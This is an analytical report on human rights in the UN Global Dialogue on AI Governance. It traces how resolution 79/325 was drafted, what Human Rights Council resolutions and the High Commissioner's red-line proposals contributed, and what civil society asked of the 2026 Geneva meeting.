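# Human rights in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

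## How human rights entered the Dialogue's mandate

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI governance with companies, civil society organisations, academics and the technical community. The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, established it on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (*Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). The same resolution also set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts serve in their personal capacity and present a report to the Dialogue each year. States had agreed to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted in September 2024.

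The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Accounts of the attendance differ. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The UN's own page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also lists 163 delegations, so 163 is the safer figure.

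A Dialogue lasts at most two days and consists of a plenary with a high-level segment for governments, the presentation of the Scientific Panel's report, and thematic discussions. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing and one from a developed country, who pick the main topics and later write the Co-Chairs' Summary. The Dialogue does not produce law. *UN AI Governance*, Global Partners Digital's guide for civil society, points out that the summary has less political weight because states do not negotiate it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly can give binding instructions within the UN, such as telling the Secretary-General to support a new forum, but it can only make recommendations to states about their conduct. Resolution 79/325 therefore requires the UN to hold the Dialogue but does not require any state to change how it uses AI.

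The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 goals that states set for 2030. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, took up the role in October 2026. The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the General Assembly's 82nd session. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (New York University's Center on International Cooperation, 2026) gives September 2027 as the date of that review.

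### The law behind the words

International human rights law consists of the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights. Its starting point is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which is not a treaty, though lawyers regard many of its provisions as customary law. In 1966 states turned its content into two treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers, among other things, privacy, expression, assembly and fair trial. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers work, health, education and a share in the benefits of scientific progress. More specialised treaties deal with racial discrimination, discrimination against women, and the rights of children and people with disabilities. A treaty binds the states that have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified each Covenant,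 but the two leading AI powers have each ratified only one. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant on civil and political rights, and the United States has signed but not ratified the one on economic, social and cultural rights.

To respect a right, a state must not violate it through its own officials or software. To protect it, the state must guard people against abuse by others, which for AI mostly means companies. A government that lets employers reject applicants with a discriminatory scoring tool, and offers the applicants no remedy, can breach a treaty even if no official used the tool. To fulfil a right, the state must take positive steps, such as building the schools or clinics the right depends on. For economic and social rights, each state must move towards full realisation within the resources it has, but the ban on discrimination applies immediately.

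Most rights can be restricted under certain conditions, though some, such as freedom from torture, can never be. Much of the human rights argument about AI concerns those conditions. A restriction must have a basis in law that is public and clear enough for people to foresee its effect (legality). It must serve an aim that the treaty accepts, such as public safety (legitimate aim). It must be the mildest measure that would achieve that aim (necessity), and the harm to the right must not outweigh the gain (proportionality). For example, police who want to run live face recognition over a demonstration to prevent violence have a legitimate aim, but the plan fails on legality if no statute authorises the cameras. If a statute does, the police still have to explain why ordinary policing would not suffice, and why spotting a few suspects justifies scanning thousands of peaceful marchers. Campaigners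 who want red lines, i.e. prohibitions or moratoriums on particular uses of AI, argue in effect that certain uses fail this test in every case.

Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly. The main text for companies is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (the UN Guiding Principles), which the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states, endorsed in 2011. They rest on three pillars: the duty of states to protect people from abuse by business, the responsibility of companies to respect human rights, and access to remedy for people whom a business has harmed. The state duty restates what treaties already require. The corporate responsibility is an expectation, and a company that ignores it breaks no international law. To meet it, companies are expected to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for ways their products could harm people's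 rights, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. Due diligence becomes a legal duty only where lawmakers write it into national law, as France did for its largest companies in 2017.

In the Global Digital Compact, states commit to uphold international human rights law throughout the life cycle of digital and emerging technologies, to bring their legislation into line with it, and to set up safeguards that include due diligence, oversight and remedy. They also call on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles and acknowledge the advisory work of OHCHR, the office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. The Compact is a political commitment and creates no new treaty duties. Most of these passages are in its chapter on a safe digital space. The chapter on AI also refers to human rights law, but its clause calling for the Dialogue is a single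 sentence about who should be involved and where the meeting should take place. The clause gives the Dialogue no human rights task, and the negotiators of 2025 had to work out the Dialogue's purpose themselves.

### The drafts of 2025

Ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain led the talks as co-facilitators. Their first paper, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February, already included human rights among the Dialogue's functions. The Dialogue was to explore how AI can contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to the "promotion and respect of Human Rights". That phrase presents AI only as a way to advance human rights, with no hint that it might also violate them.

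The zero draft of 19 March, the first full text of the resolution, kept this construction. Paragraph 14 of the draft, which the International Chamber of Commerce reprinted with its comments (ICC, 2025), lists human rights among the things to which AI can contribute, between the development goals and linguistic diversity. This was the text's only mention of human rights, as seven civil society organisations complained in Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025).

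After five readings of the zero draft, the co-facilitators issued a first revision (Rev1) on 15 May, which made human rights a separate function of the Dialogue instead of part of the one on the development goals. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Dialogue would now "discuss measures" to respect, protect and promote human rights in the field of AI. Another function was to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI. Human rights arguably never had a stronger place in the negotiations, because "in the field of AI" covers harms as well as benefits, and "measures" are actions that governments take.

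Rev2, of 4 June, is the second revision of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, as the later drafts were titled. The co-facilitators kept human rights separate from transparency, accountability and oversight, as items (e) and (f) of paragraph 4. But they turned the functions into six subjects for discussion, dropped the instruction to discuss measures, and placed all the subjects under the single purpose of enabling AI to contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to closing digital divides. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) describes Rev2 as a clear regression, chiefly because it reduced the role of non-governmental participants, though it says some of the language on human rights had become stronger. That language is stronger than in the zero draft, but an improvement over Rev1 is hard to see, at least in paragraph 4.

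In Rev3 of the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities*, dated 24 June, the co-facilitators added a seventh subject (open-source software, open data and open AI models) and did not change the human rights item. Item (f) still concerned transparency, accountability and robust human oversight of AI systems "in compliance with international law". Rev4, dated 17 July, changed this ending to "in a manner that complies with international law", and the Assembly adopted that wording in resolution 79/325.

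The old phrase was ambiguous because "in compliance" could describe either the AI systems or the oversight of them. The new phrase, "in a manner that", refers more clearly to how people exercise oversight. A government that supervised AI companies by reading all their users' messages would then be exercising oversight in the wrong manner. The legal standard is the same in both versions, however, and neither creates a duty for anyone. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) treats the agenda topics as unchanged from Rev3, which seems right in substance. "International law" is also a wider term than "human rights law". It includes sovereignty and the rule against intervention in other states' affairs, so delegations with quite different aims can be content with item (f).

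The co-facilitators hoped that Rev4 would be the final text. In their covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put it under a silence procedure, meaning that it would stand unless a delegation objected by 1 p.m. the next day. A delegation presumably did object, because the UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) comes with a fifth revision dated 1 August. On 26 August the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, which means only that no state asked for a recorded vote. States that stayed silent may still dislike particular phrases. The UN reported that in the debate Denmark welcomed the result on behalf of the European Union and mentioned the impact of AI on human rights. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries that had earlier objected to the draft, joined the consensus with a statement on development and capacity-building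 that does not mention human rights (Group of 77, 2025).

### What paragraph 4 allows

In the final text of paragraph 4, the UN General Assembly established the Dialogue as a platform for discussing international cooperation, sharing experience and holding open discussions on AI governance. The stated purpose is development, "with a view to enabling artificial intelligence to contribute to" the development goals and to closing digital divides between and within countries. Human rights is item (e) of seven subjects listed under that purpose, after the words "including with regard to". The other six are trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, the social and other implications of AI, the interoperability of governance approaches, transparency with accountability and oversight, and open-source AI.

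The link between the list and the purpose has two possible readings. Rev2 introduced the list with "including through discussions on", which made the items topics of discussion and nothing else. The wording since Rev3, "including with regard to", is looser. A delegation that wants little talk of rights could attach the list to the purpose and argue that human rights are in order only insofar as they bear on what AI does for development. The wider reading, on which human rights are a topic in their own right, has more support. It fits the earlier draft and the way the co-chairs of the Geneva meeting grouped the seven subjects into four thematic clusters, which are the subject sessions of the 2026 Dialogue. In the outline that the UN published before the meeting, the fourth cluster is on human rights and consists of items (e) and (f).

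The development purpose is also connected to human rights. Paragraph 4 has a footnote to resolution 70/1, the 2030 Agenda, in which states grounded the Sustainable Development Goals in the Universal Declaration and the human rights treaties. A poor country that asks for access to computing power can present this as a claim to share in the benefits of science under the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. But the two aims can conflict. A digital identity system, for example, might bring welfare payments to millions of people and also let the police track each of them. The purpose clause supports the payments. Only item (e) gives critics a basis for objecting, and paragraph 4 contains no rule for which aim should prevail.

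This placement allows any participant to raise surveillance, discrimination, remedies or corporate due diligence, and allows the co-chairs to give these a session and write about them afterwards, but none of this is compulsory. Under paragraph 7, the co-chairs identify the main topics, and a later pair could cover human rights within a session on another topic. No state has to report on its conduct, answer criticism or assess a proposal against the treaties it has ratified. Resolution 79/325 does not refer to any human rights treaty or to the UN Guiding Principles.

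The preamble supplies some of the missing content by recalling two earlier Assembly resolutions. Resolution 78/213 concerns human rights and digital technologies, and resolution 78/265, of March 2024, calls on states to refrain from using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. Recalling a resolution does not make it part of the Dialogue's mandate, but it gives delegations agreed language to quote. The order of items in paragraph 4 also does not reduce states' obligations under human rights treaties. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect people's privacy and free expression whether or not anyone raises these rights in Geneva or New York.

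### Military AI and the role of OHCHR

The preamble sets one firm limit, which is that the activities of the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel "are limited to the non-military domain". The wording became stricter over successive drafts. Rev2 noted only that the commitments in the Global Digital Compact concern the non-military domain, and Rev3 stated that the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. The negotiators extended the limit to the activities of the two new bodies in Rev4, and the final text kept it.

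Human rights organisations had reason to worry about the exclusion of military AI, because many AI systems have both civilian and military uses. Global Partners Digital warned in June 2025 that the exclusion might leave out systems with clear consequences for human rights. The same image-recognition software can search for a suspect at a railway station and for a target in a war. On its ordinary meaning, the resolution draws the line by purpose, so the mandate covers police, border control and welfare agencies but not armies. The resolution contains no definition that would settle whether the mandate covers intelligence services, which often do both civilian and military work. The International Court of Justice has held that human rights law continues to apply in armed conflict, alongside the law of war, so the exclusion removes military AI from the Dialogue without changing existing legal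 duties. Military AI still came up at the opening session. In UNOG Newsroom's report on the session, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Secretary-General António Guterres speaks of civilian AI chips moving to the battlefield and of "killer robots" already in use there.

The resolution does not mention OHCHR. The co-facilitators' zero draft asked for a secretariat that drew on the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The final version of paragraph 10 refers more broadly to "United Nations system-wide capacities" and names only an inter-agency working group on AI. In practice, according to Global Partners Digital, the secretariat consists of the ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office. The resolution also contains no link to the UN's procedures for examining states' human rights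 records, such as the Universal Periodic Review, in which every state answers questions from other states.

Resolution 79/325 does not name OHCHR, but the High Commissioner can still speak about AI because the General Assembly gave the post a mandate for all human rights in 1993. UNESCO also brings its own recommendation on the ethics of AI, which covers human rights in some detail. But a secretariat prepares background papers and programmes, and OHCHR has no assured part in that work. Paragraph 10 also asks for support "within existing resources", so OHCHR has to pay for any contribution from its existing budget.

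### From a declaration to common understandings

The negotiators spent much of their effort on what should come out of the Dialogue beyond a summary. Each version had a different answer.

| Text (2025) | Planned result | Way of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | Co-chairs' summary only | Co-chairs write it |
| Rev1, 15 May | General Assembly declaration on AI governance | Informal consultations by the co-chairs before a Dialogue in New York |
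| Rev2, 4 June | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | The review itself |
| Rev3, 24 June | General Assembly resolution before the review | Consultations under two specially appointed co-facilitators |
| Rev4, 17 July | Declaration, open to endorsement by stakeholders | Intergovernmental negotiations under the co-facilitators of the review |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | "Common understandings" on priority areas | Intergovernmental consultations under the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue |

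CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) identifies this last step, in paragraph 8, as the most significant difference between Rev4 and the adopted text, and reports that the resolution planned in Rev3 had been contentious. Delegations negotiate a declaration line by line and the result carries the authority of all of them, while consultations can end in something much less formal. Paragraph 8 still has the verb "agree", however, so the co-chairs of 2027 will need more than their own account of what speakers said. The form of the agreement remains open, as does whether the Assembly has to adopt it. The paragraph also refers to "priority areas" without listing any, which leaves delegations free to include human rights or leave them out.

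Not all human rights advocates wanted a declaration, so its loss may not have been a defeat for human rights. Global Partners Digital had asked the Dialogue to avoid outcomes negotiated only among states. ICC, which represents business, supported non-binding outcomes because participants would not have to argue over wording. A negotiated declaration might have put human rights law into a text on AI governance that every state had accepted. It might also have contained weaker human rights language than the 2024 Compact, and governments could then have cited it as the newer consensus. Which was more likely depends on how many states would have resisted the stronger language, and how hard.

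Paragraph 4 could change in 2027. Rev2 provided that the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel "shall be reviewed" together with the Compact, whereas under paragraph 12 of the final text the Assembly "may" consider whether their terms of reference continue. A state that wants human rights in the purpose clause could propose it then, but would risk another state proposing to drop item (e).

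## What the Human Rights Council and the High Commissioner contributed

OHCHR helped to prepare the human rights session in Geneva, although resolution 79/325 gives it no role. In the United Nations' transcript, *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, Peggy Hicks, a director at OHCHR, opens the session and says that her office and the World Bank led the planning within the UN system. OHCHR could draw on years of earlier work. Since 2019 the Human Rights Council has adopted a resolution on new digital technologies every second year, usually with a request for further study. These resolutions do not bind states. They matter to the Dialogue mainly as a source of wording on AI that governments have already accepted, or at least not blocked.

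### Four resolutions on digital technologies

South Korea started the series with resolution 41/11 of July 2019, which dealt with digital technologies in general. In it, the Council asked its Advisory Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, to report on the possible effects of these technologies on human rights. In resolution 47/23 of July 2021, the Council asked OHCHR to hold expert consultations and report on two narrower questions: how technology companies should apply the UN Guiding Principles, and how human rights relate to technical standards. The second question matters because engineers who write a standard for face recognition may decide which error rates are acceptable before any parliament considers them.

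AI became the main subject in 2023. Global Partners Digital (2023), which followed the negotiations, describes a move from diagnosis to substance. In resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), the Council listed uses of AI that can seriously endanger rights without safeguards, including face recognition, tracking, behavioural prediction and the scoring of individuals. It also stressed that "certain applications of artificial intelligence present an unacceptable risk to human rights". This comes close to setting red lines, but the sentence is in the preamble and the Council did not specify which applications.

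Paragraph 3 of resolution 53/29 covers the whole life cycle of an AI system. The Council wanted attention to impact assessments, due diligence, remedies, human oversight, training data audited for bias, and regulators with enough capacity to enforce the rules. It also wanted AI-supported decisions to be explainable, taking into account their level of risk to human rights. The paragraph introduces these points with "highlights the importance of the need to", which is among the weakest wording used in UN drafting. The Council made firmer requests of OHCHR, asking it to map the UN's existing work in the field and identify gaps, continue its work with technology companies, and expand its capacity to advise states that ask for help.

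The Council adopted resolution 53/29 without a vote. AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023) names the main sponsors as Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea, and reports that China and India disassociated themselves from the consensus. China's representative objected to "controversial content" but did not ask for a vote. The official record of the adoption therefore omits at least two dissents, including one from a leading AI power.

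The same six states led resolution 59/11, which the Council adopted on 7 July 2025, again without a vote, according to the UN's record of *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025). Forty states tabled the draft. Thirty were European, not counting Armenia and Georgia, and Morocco was the only African state. The United States, China and India were not among the forty. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *UN Human Rights Council Adopts ROK-led Resolution* (2025) that more than 60 states eventually co-sponsored the text.

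Resolution 59/11 introduced a concern with the consistency of UN advice on AI. By 2025 several UN bodies were producing such advice, and it could conflict. One expert might tell a company to keep detailed logs so that people can challenge its decisions, while another might tell it to delete personal data quickly to protect privacy. According to the ministry, the Council asked OHCHR to convene regular meetings of the UN's human rights bodies, to report on the obligations of states and the responsibilities of companies, and to hold a meeting open to governments, business, engineers and academics. The Council also stressed the need for clear, concise and practical guidance. Seven weeks later the General Assembly established the Dialogue as an additional forum.

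South Korea used 59/11 in Geneva to present access to AI as a right. No human rights treaty explicitly contains such a right. The closest is the right to share in the benefits of science, which the Council had linked to closing digital divides in paragraph 4 of 53/29. That supports a claim against one's own government, but it is much harder to derive a duty on rich states or companies to hand over chips or models. The idea is still politically useful because it gives governments that mainly want access to AI a reason to talk about human rights. The risk is that a ministry could cite a right to AI to justify introducing a system before anyone has assessed it.

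### The AI resolution of October 2026

The Council adopted 28 resolutions at its June and July 2026 session, according to the Universal Rights Group's *Report on the 62nd session of the Human Rights Council* (2026), and dealt with AI as part of other subjects. The most relevant resolution was on disinformation. In it, the Council warned that generative AI speeds up the manipulation of information, as Media Rights Agenda reports in *UN Human Rights Council Urges Governments to Respect, Protect Freedom of Expression*. Forty mostly European states had tabled the draft, *Role of States in countering the negative impact of disinformation* (2026). Paragraph 11 of the draft calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. The sponsors took this almost word for word from General Assembly resolution 78/265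 of 2024. They also wanted OHCHR to study AI and disinformation.

On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted resolution 63/15 without a vote. It was the Council's first detailed resolution on AI alone. The legal scholar Yuval Shany counts 13 sponsors from four UN regions in *Towards a global AI human rights law*, published by the Institute for Ethics in AI. Bangladesh and other Global South states led the resolution, as Velez (2026) writes in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters*, for the International Commission of Jurists. Resolution 63/15 had far fewer sponsors than resolution 59/11, and different states led it.

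Velez highlights the demand in resolution 63/15 that technical capacity should not be concentrated in a few hands. According to Shany, the Council also called for technology transfer, access to open models and the full participation of developing countries. It reaffirmed that international law applies to the design, development, use and governance of AI, and asked states to consider human rights when they write their own rules, allowing for national contexts and capacities. The preamble refers to the 2026 Dialogue and the Scientific Panel's preliminary report, so the 2027 co-chairs could cite the resolution as the Council's own contribution to their meeting. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

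In *HRC63* (2026), published by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), civil society organisations praised the attention to economic and social rights and to environmental damage. They regretted that the Council had not dealt sufficiently with AI-enabled surveillance or with freedom of assembly and association. A comparison with the Council's 2023 text, 53/29, partly supports them. There the Council named both freedoms among the rights that digital technologies put at risk, and explicitly mentioned face recognition and tracking. The new text, 63/15, gives more space to development and seems to give less to protest. Shany's list of the rights at risk under 63/15 includes privacy and profiling but neither freedom.

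### From a moratorium to red lines

High Commissioners have usually gone further than the Council. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then High Commissioner, published a report on privacy in the digital age (A/HRC/48/31). She called on states to ban AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law, and to impose a moratorium on the sale and use of other systems that pose a high risk to human rights until adequate safeguards exist. She also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces until the authorities could show that the technology met privacy standards and did not discriminate.

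A moratorium of this kind shifts the burden of proof. A police force that wants to use face recognition must first show that it can do so lawfully, whereas normally the people it scans would have to complain afterwards. Bachelet's first proposal resembles the wording of resolution 78/265 and the 2026 disinformation draft, but neither text includes a halt to sales.

Volker Türk succeeded Bachelet in October 2022 and was still in office when the Council's autumn session opened on 7 September 2026. In November 2025 he told the UN's business and human rights forum that generative AI could become a modern Frankenstein's monster. His demands had become more concrete by September 2026. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he called for red lines and for independent verification of AI safety. He wanted the states where AI companies are based and the states in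 their supply chains to agree on shared limits, and he announced letters urging the companies to reduce risks at once.

Any single state could adopt Bachelet's moratorium for its own police or market. Türk's common limits depend on the few governments that host the leading developers, and verification requires those developers to open their systems to outsiders. His approach is harder to achieve, but it suits the problem of increasingly powerful models better, since one country's ban does little about a model that a company trains elsewhere.

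### Türk's argument in Geneva

Türk opened his speech to the Dialogue on 7 July 2026 by comparing AI with medicines. A new drug goes through 10 to 15 years of trials and review, many drugs fail, and mistakes still happen. With AI, he said in the United Nations transcript, the public has to accept the benefits on faith. The comparison works well as a point about the burden of proof, because a drug company must show that its product is safe before selling it, but it is weaker as a model for regulation. A drug trial tests a product for a particular condition, while one language model may be used to draft letters, screen job applicants and advise on welfare claims, and no single trial covers all of those uses. Human rights law also obliges states to protect people but leaves them much of the choice of means, and it does not prescribe approval before sale.

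Türk argued that the standard should be human rights because AI is a matter of power over data, markets, resources and information, and human rights are "a check on the exercise of power". He compared the public to K., the land surveyor in Kafka's *The Castle*, who never comes to understand the authority he is dealing with. His examples were decisions on whether someone gets a job or a loan, and on whether they must return to a country where they could face torture. These differ legally because returning a person to torture breaches an absolute prohibition that binds the state, while a bank or an employer usually makes the other two decisions. In those cases, the effect of human rights law depends on what the state requires of the business.

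Türk denied that regulation and innovation conflict. He argued that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because of their safety standards. These examples show that strict rules and a large industry can coexist, but not that the rules have no drawbacks. During the 10 to 15 years in his opening example, patients also wait for drugs that turn out to work. A more defensible claim would be that delay is justified when a system decides about someone's liberty or livelihood, and that a spelling checker needs very little delay.

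The most practical part of Türk's speech concerned human oversight, which he said must not be a rubber stamp. An identified person needs authority, competence, time and independence, and the power to change or stop the system. Many existing arrangements would fail this test. For example, an official who has two minutes to confirm each automated refusal of a benefit may have the authority and training but not the time. An employee whose manager counts every disagreement with the software as an error is not independent.

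Scale makes these conditions harder to meet. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister on the panel that followed, spoke of a government platform that processes 52 million administrative transactions a day. Since nobody can review each one, oversight would have to mean that a named person monitors patterns and can suspend the service, while people with serious complaints get an individual review. Türk's list is compatible with this, but he did not say which decisions always need a human.

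### How far the existing law reaches

Türk said that international human rights law is already a binding framework. It does bind states, within the limits of what each has ratified, but it reaches companies mainly through national legislation, which is weak when the company is abroad. For example, if a tenant in Nairobi loses a flat because of a scoring model from California, Kenya must protect the tenant, but its regulator may be unable to inspect the model. The United States has long held that its duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights end at its borders, a position the treaty's expert committee rejects.

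The law is also imprecise. In *International*, a note on the Assembly's 2024 resolution, the law firm Baker McKenzie says the exact obligations on AI are vague and considers this a central problem for developers. A prohibition of discrimination, for example, does not specify which measure of fairness an engineer should use or how large a difference between groups is tolerable, so governments and courts have to decide.

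Panellists in Geneva disagreed about how much of the law needs rethinking. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, saw the gap in implementation and accountability, since the principles are well established. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a centre for communication governance at the National Law University in Delhi, argued in the same United Nations session that existing rights will "have to be sort of reinterpreted and evolved". Both can be right, depending on the harm. A court can apply the ban on discrimination to a biased hiring tool today. The difficult cases are those the panel discussed:

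- **Manipulation.** Kakkar asked what freedom of thought means when systems target and influence people individually. El Fallah Seghrouchni added that such effects take place inside a person and are hard to measure or even notice. The right to hold one's own thoughts is absolute, so courts would need a threshold. Without one, ordinary advertising might count as a violation.
- **Group harms.** Kakkar wanted more attention to communities, because some harms appear only when someone monitors a whole society. If a model slightly lowers the credit scores of an entire district, no single resident may be able to prove a loss. UN complaint procedures generally require an individual victim.
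- **Chains of AI agents.** When several agents contribute to a decision, El Fallah Seghrouchni said, nobody knows how to divide the responsibility. For public services she proposed documentation of each agent's role, a named human in charge and redress at a speed that matches the system's.

AI agents complicate responsibility less for governments than for companies. A state is responsible for its public services whichever agent made the mistake, so a victim does not have to trace the error to establish the state's responsibility. In a private dispute between a customer, a bank and three software suppliers, the outcome may depend on which agent made the mistake.

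Nathalie Smuha's *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021) examines broader objections from scholars, who have criticised human rights as too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract a basis for governing AI. She rejects all four charges. There are good replies to each: states from every region have ratified the treaties, rights such as free assembly protect collective life, human rights are a minimum that other rules can supplement, and general wording lets courts apply old rights to new technology. But Smuha argues that appeals to human rights will fall short unless states turn those rights into specific legal rules and strengthen enforcement. This is a fair criticism of the Council's resolutions, which repeat principles much more often than they make them specific.

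Evelyn Douek's *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) is about social media, but her objection also applies to AI. Human rights law often permits several answers to the same question, so a company can adopt its vocabulary, gain legitimacy and change little. Defenders can reply that the tests of necessity and proportionality at least force a company to give reasons that outsiders can challenge. That reply is only convincing if the company publishes its reasons and someone independent can reject them, and the UN has no body with that power over AI companies.

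### Advice, work with companies and the shortage of money

OHCHR runs an advisory service on human rights in the digital space, which gives governments, companies and others expert advice on request. A ministry drafting an AI law could ask, for example, whether the law's exemptions for the police are too wide. The service cannot inspect anyone who does not ask. States acknowledged it in the Global Digital Compact, which limits it to existing and voluntary resources. In Geneva, Türk also pointed to new guidelines on protecting children online and announced the Human Rights Data Exchange, a service that provides evidence of where rights are under threat.

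B-Tech, a project OHCHR started in 2019, works with technology companies. Its staff explain how to apply the UN Guiding Principles to digital products, bring companies together to compare practices, and have published a taxonomy of human rights harms from generative AI. The Council supported this work in resolution 53/29 by requesting a consultation and a report that would cover AI. Participation is voluntary, so B-Tech is most useful to companies that already want to improve.

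Most organisations that use AI did not build it. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights (2025), a body of independent experts, devoted a report to states and businesses that buy and deploy AI systems. Public purchasing may be one of the quicker ways to make human rights standards legally binding on a supplier. A health ministry, for example, can require an impact assessment and a right to audit in its contract without waiting for a new treaty or statute.

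The UN lacks the money for all of this. In June 2025 the High Commissioner told the Council that OHCHR could not deliver some of the activities the Council had ordered for 2025 or 2026. UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council concludes fifty ninth regular session* (2025) records the Council's concern, expressed at the same session in which it gave OHCHR the new tasks in 59/11. The problem persisted in 2026, when the agenda of the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council* included an updated assessment of what OHCHR could not deliver. According to ISHR, cost-saving measures have already reduced reporting and resources for about one in four of the Council's thematic experts.

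The Universal Rights Group blames the Council as well as the budget. It argues that states and campaigners keep negotiating longer texts with stronger language and neglect applying existing standards within countries. This criticism is only partly fair for AI, because manipulation and chains of agents raise questions that the older standards leave open. But the same funds have to cover both studies of those questions and lawyers who advise ministries. In 2026 the General Assembly's budget committee scrapped the rule that made the UN return unspent cash to member states. This should ease the cash shortage, but it does not reserve money for work on AI.

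## What was asked for in Geneva and what the summary recorded

Seven civil society organisations wrote to the co-facilitators on 4 April 2025 because they wanted human rights law at the centre of the Dialogue. In the letter, which Article 19 published, they asked for a mandate based on international law, including refugee law and the law of war, and for a clear role for OHCHR. They complained that the zero draft contained nothing on high-risk uses of AI such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. But they opposed any attempt by states to regulate AI through negotiated outcomes of the Dialogue, because this would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN.

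A year later, the same seven organisations asked for more through the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026), a group of 25 organisations to which they all belong. In its submission of 7 May 2026, the coalition urged the Dialogue to issue recommendations on prohibited AI practices, to develop standards for the moratoriums that OHCHR had called for in 2021, and to make human rights and gender equality a standing agenda item. Recommendations are not regulation, so these requests do not strictly contradict the organisations' earlier position. But if states may not negotiate the recommendations, the co-chairs have to write them, and their text carries less weight than one negotiated by states.

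Some governments supported a similar approach. In 2025, the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of 41 states, issued a joint statement on AI and human rights, a political text that is not legally binding. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #75 Shaping Global AI Governance Through Multistakeholder Action* covers the June session where the alliance presented it. Panellists there wanted more states to adopt binding frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI.

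In Geneva, according to EJIL: Talk!, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for human-centric AI "grounded in international human rights law". Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights in their statements. Some members of the Group of 77 did address the subject individually, however. Uruguay is a member, and so is Brazil, which spoke in the human rights session about due diligence and platform liability.

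### Four demands

The most modest demand was for one sentence in the Co-Chairs' Summary acknowledging that human rights law already applies to how people design, sell, use and govern AI systems. Five civil society coalitions made this demand in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The sentence would create no new duty, but it would make it harder for a government to argue that it needs new international norms before acting against a harmful system. The Human Rights Council reaffirmed much the same point in resolution 63/15 three months after the Geneva meeting, so campaigners no longer depend on the Dialogue for it.

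The second demand was for compulsory human rights due diligence and impact assessment before anyone puts a system into use. In its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business asked for minimum safeguards for high-risk systems that would be "binding on companies, not merely encouraged". These included disclosure of risks, independent audits and structured red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. The institute also wanted the Dialogue to address what leverage exists when a major AI company refuses to take part or comply. The Global Digital Rights Coalition wanted both foundation models and the applications built on them to be assessed before and after deployment. A hospital, for example, can test the diagnostic tool it buys, but usually not the model underneath. However, the coalition asked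 the Dialogue itself only for guidelines on good practice.

Campaigners also wanted red lines, and a right to remedy with someone accountable for each decision. Zachary Lampell of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) raised both demands in the human rights session. Elizabeth Tan of UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, gave the example of AI tools that translate asylum interviews or sort cases. An error can deprive someone of access to asylum, and the applicant may not know how the authorities reached the decision. A remedy therefore requires an explanation and an official with the power to change the result. The five coalitions also asked for clear deadlines. Jhalak Kakkar, the Delhi-based panellist, said that harm is hard to prove because people rarely have access to the model that harmed them. She suggested that companies might have to show that they caused no harm.

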